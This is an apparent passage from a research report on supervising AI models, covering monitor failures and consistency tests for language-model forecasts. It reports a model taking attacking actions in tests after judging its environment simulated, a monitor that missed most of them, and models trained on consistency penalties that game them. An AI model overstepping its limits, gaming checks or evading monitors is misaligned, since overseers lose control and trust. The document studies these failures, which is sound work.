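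The cause may still resemble KataGo's. Anthropic found no single root cause, but suggests models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. Like KataGo's way of counting liberties, that assumption is nearly always correct in training. Mythos 5's training also omitted some exercises that teach models to respect limits. Anthropic now considers that a mistake, and a version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning.

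Testing before release gave no warning of the Mythos 5 incident, and one type of monitoring would probably have missed it. Anthropic had never tested a task with no permitted solution in an environment that showed signs of being both real and simulated. One of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

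### When rare failures matter

Some failures will never matter outside a laboratory. Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which Black can always win by answering each threat in the obvious way. People find this easy, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The position looks nothing like one from a real game, so players have no practical reason to care. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that a deliberate search can find behaviour too rare to come up in use.

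Anthropic expects the behaviour in its incidents to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but Anthropic had switched the filters off for the tests. On this view, the seven runs are evidence that a rare fault does damage only when several protections fail together.

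Even a low failure rate matters when a model is widely used. If a model answers a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million queries happens 1,000 times a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. At the same recorded rate, clumsy translations would be a nuisance, but break-ins would be a disaster.

Failure rates also change when conditions change, and this seems the more serious problem. One configuration error led all four Opus 4.7 runs to attack the same company, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. In Go, other players changed the conditions. KataGo had lost almost no games to the ring until the adversary found it, and then Pelrine began using it to win game after game. A clean record would not have helped anyone predict either change, because it was collected under different conditions.

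Developers can test some changed conditions in advance by breaking an assumption that has always held, such as by opening a connection that the instructions say is closed. Anthropic now includes such misconfigured exercises in its pre-release tests.

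## Consistency tests as a way to supervise language models

A supervisor who can't check a language model's answers can still look for answers that contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues used this method to prove that superhuman chess engines make errors, without knowing the right evaluation of any position. Language models can be tested this way on far more subjects, because people can ask them related questions about almost anything. But few questions are related as exactly as a chess position and its rotation.

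### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts of future events. They used four rules:

- *Negation:* the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- *Paraphrasing:* rewording a question must not change the forecast.
- *Monotonicity:* forecasts for successive years must respect the only direction a quantity can move in. The 100-metre world record, for example, can't get slower.
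- *Bayes' rule:* P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B both happen.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The table shows how often strong violations occurred. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, prompted for negation |
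|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows use different scales. A negation failure counts as strong only if the sum of the two probabilities is more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 points counts as strong. GPT-4 was therefore not necessarily five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

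The prompt worked for negation but did not help with the other rules. Each of those had five more failures, which could be chance. A different prompt, meant to make the models consistent across paraphrases, did not clearly achieve even that. This matters because a supervisor can test only a limited number of rules, and hopes that passing them is evidence of consistency on the rest.

In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to ten altered versions of each with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues think failures were rarer here because each suspect's description contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. But a simple rule can be unjust even when applied consistently, and a model that denied everyone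 bail would have passed the test.

Both models are long obsolete. Neither was superhuman at these tasks, so their failures are not blind spots in this report's sense, but the failures do show that the method works outside games.

### A bet against two incoherent forecasts

Violations of different rules are hard to compare when each rule has its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts ten rules on one scale by measuring how much money a trader could make from each contradiction without risk.

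Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance under one wording and a 40% chance under another. If the forecaster traded at those prices, a trader could pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, sell an identical ticket for 70 cents, and keep 30 cents whatever happened. If the prices stayed fixed, the trader could repeat this forever, so the total profit would be unlimited however small the contradiction.

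Paleka and colleagues therefore use a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a probability from *p* to *r* earns ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The best trade against 70% and 40% moves both to 55.5%, with these results:

- If the event happens: ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) ≈ −0.232 + 0.327 = 0.095
- If it doesn't: ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) ≈ 0.394 − 0.299 = 0.095

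The trader earns 0.095 either way, and this guaranteed profit is the size of the violation. For two wordings with probabilities *p* and *q*, it equals

−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)))

The measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60% loses about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check. A forecaster who says 89% and 1% is also ten points away from a total of 100% but loses nearly six times as much, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second puts that chance at only 1%.

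By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Consistency would be more useful to a supervisor if it also indicated which models to trust. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using forecasters built on eight language models and questions that had already resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

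Forecasters with larger consistency violations tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. The correlation for a rule about conditional probabilities was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with larger violations were, if anything, more accurate.

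Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency predicted the Brier score somewhat better than the exam did in this small group of forecasters, and a supervisor can measure it years before the questions resolve. But a supervisor can't tell from a correlation across models which of one model's answers are wrong.

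### Results on recent models

Current models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave a 40.0% chance to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise, and 81.7% to one or the other, though the first two add up to 78.3%. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked across all 14 forecasts.

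That profit varied a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents to 20 cents, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Measuring coherence also distinguished models much more quickly, separating 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most coherent, ahead of far more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee coherence, at least on this one kind of question and at the models' default settings.

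In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant detail, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, made the model's forecasts less coherent. When it answered all 14 questions in one session, the contradictions almost disappeared. Asking related questions together therefore helps a user who wants coherent forecasts, but a supervisor looking for errors should ask them separately, because a model given the whole set can adjust its answers to agree.

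Making a model's answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

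The table compares several repairs tested on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. It shows the change in the Brier score and in the size of violations among outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

| Repair | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
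| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model reconciles forecasts without training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two repairs that left some violations did more for accuracy than the two that removed them all, one of which made accuracy worse. Much of the best repair's improvement came from the written reasoning, without which the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. That repair also learned from real outcomes, which a supervisor doesn't have for questions that never resolve.

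### Consistent and wrong

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti to specify exactly what passing every consistency check would establish. Under the theorem, nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against a set of forecasts if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Once a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that it is incoherent. But the distribution could still be badly wrong, as it would be for a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

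People can also be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other, but only 60% were right.

In the same study, however, consistency was enough to train a better judge. Wen and colleagues searched for a set of labels that did not contradict each other and that a model with only pretraining could predict from one another. This gave 80% accuracy on the blog posts. The method did as well as using the true answers there, and also on maths solutions and common misconceptions. They then used it in place of human ratings to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained on human ratings, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model did the scoring,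 so the comparison can't reveal errors that the scoring model shares.

The method finds whatever concept is already most salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They made that task impossible on purpose, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that similar methods also fail on more realistic tasks. Some methods labelled political statements by their leaning when the task was to judge whether they were true. Performance also suffered when nearly all the training examples were correct, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code, and when some questions had no right answer. No method they tried handled any of these problems reliably, and combining methods only partly helped.

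Blind spots are particularly hard for consistency tests to detect because their errors agree with each other. An engine that miscounts a ring's liberties in the same way on every rotated board passes the rotation check. Playing out the engine's recommended moves would expose the error, since KataGo's estimate collapses just before it loses the ring, but only if the tester starts from a position with a doomed ring.

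### Training on the checks

Developers could also train a model to contradict itself less. The risk is that it learns to pass the checks without becoming more accurate.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ordinary facts while penalising it for any guaranteed profit a trader could make from its answers. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together fell to chance. The collapsed models avoided the penalty either by giving everything a 50% probability or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the truth. Adding a reward for accuracy on statements of known truth prevented collapse in eight of ten new runs, though one of four runs with a larger model still collapsed.

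The same thing happens when the reward is agreement among a model's own attempts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the most common answer. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On one set of problems, accuracy then peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and fell sharply, while agreement rose steeply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes an example in which a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but then gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated problem about a wheel.

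Having a few true answers helps a lot. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the gains by stopping training when accuracy on a small set of solved problems began to fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's judgments collapsed in a similar way, but giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that most falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, are hard for a model to hold consistently because they clash with what it learned in pretraining. This is a plausible reason for optimism about well-documented facts, but it is less reassuring for questions on which the training text is sparse or repeats a common mistake.

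*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) helps explain when training a model on its own majority answers works. Each training step adds up adjustments from many problems. The adjustments that correct labels have in common grow in proportion to the number of problems *B*, while unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only like √*B*. With enough problems, the errors hardly change the direction of the step. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels left the direction intact. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined it, because errors with a common direction also grow in proportion to *B*. A model's blind spots therefore do more harm as training labels than its scattered mistakes, which are fairly harmless.

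Training on real outcomes can make a model more consistent without rewarding consistency for its own sake. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained to forecast events became 15% less exploitable across the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues, although it did worse on the negation check.

### Rules that hold only roughly

A chess engine that scores a board and its rotation differently has made an error. When a language model answers two related questions differently, the model isn't necessarily wrong, because the fault may lie in the questions.

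A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, and two questions that look like opposites may both resolve to "no" if their detailed terms leave a gap. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but concede that they may have missed some bad ones. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the related questions and another model filter them. The researchers then reviewed 150 of the approved sets themselves and found no errors, which suggests that fewer than 2% of the approved sets are faulty.

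A test with some faulty question pairs is good enough for a model that often contradicts itself, but not for a very consistent one. Suppose 2% of the pairs are faulty and each produces a false alarm, while the model really contradicts itself on one pair in 1,000. Someone then has to read about twenty false alarms for every real contradiction.

In other areas, some of the rules have exceptions. If one research plan is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first should be better than the third. But adding a control experiment improves a plan only if the experiment is worth the resources it takes. Forecasts can also affect what they predict, for example when a government prevents a shortage because a model warned of it. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't allow for this.

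Even a faithful paraphrase may carry information for a model that has only learned to predict text. Dragonevskiy gives a simplified example in which one author believes a claim and another denies it, and they write equally often but in different styles. If 70% of the text in the first style comes from the believer, the best prediction is that text in that style will affirm the claim 70% of the time, and text in the other style 30% of the time. Both predictions are correct, and more data won't change them, but they contradict each other as answers to a user who happened to choose one style or the other. Later training can teach a model to ignore such cues, but developers have to aim for that.

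### What supervisors can take from game engines

The most transferable lesson from Go and chess is to search for failures deliberately. Fluri and colleagues tested a legal model by rewording facts in human rights cases. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the verdict only in close cases, but rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings that no violation had occurred. Part of this search can be automated. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to find profitable bets, and it learned to put 75% of its stakes on valid ones without labels identifying them. The search mostly requires computing and queries, and Andrews and Sarkar needed about 365,000 queries to study one narrow kind of forecast.

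After developers repair a system, someone has to search for failures again from scratch. KataGo networks that resisted the known ring attacks still lost to newly trained adversaries. Similarly, when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a language model's forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but not reliably on others, and no more accurate. Supervisors should therefore keep some kinds of check out of training. This takes substantial resources, because finding new attacks takes far more compute than training against them, at least in Go, and because a check that developers have used for training is no longer a fair test.

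An average score can hide a failure. One 7-billion-parameter model in Dragonevskiy's study had a median violation of almost zero, yet for 13% of statements, a trader could make a large profit just by asking in two different formats. These failures clustered in questions about mountain heights and river lengths. Evaluators can expose such failures by reporting results separately for each kind of question and wording, and looking at the worst group. This requires many more tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, so 50 groups would need about 15,000, each with an answer that someone can check.

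Finally, supervisors can limit the harm from a single evaluator's error. Adding more evaluators of the same kind helps only a little, because judge models tend to share errors, as experiments by Zhou and by Yue and Vance showed. Evidence of a different kind helps more, such as a small share of true answers, a judge that has to commit to its own answer first, or a monitor without access to the model's reasoning. One such monitor flagged far more of Claude Mythos 5's actions after Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

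Supervisors have the fewest true answers to check a model against in the areas where they most need them. In those areas, they can still require a person's approval before a model's verdict triggers anything irreversible, such as releasing software or moving money. This causes delay, and the approval adds little protection if the person sees only the same persuasive answer that fooled the evaluator.
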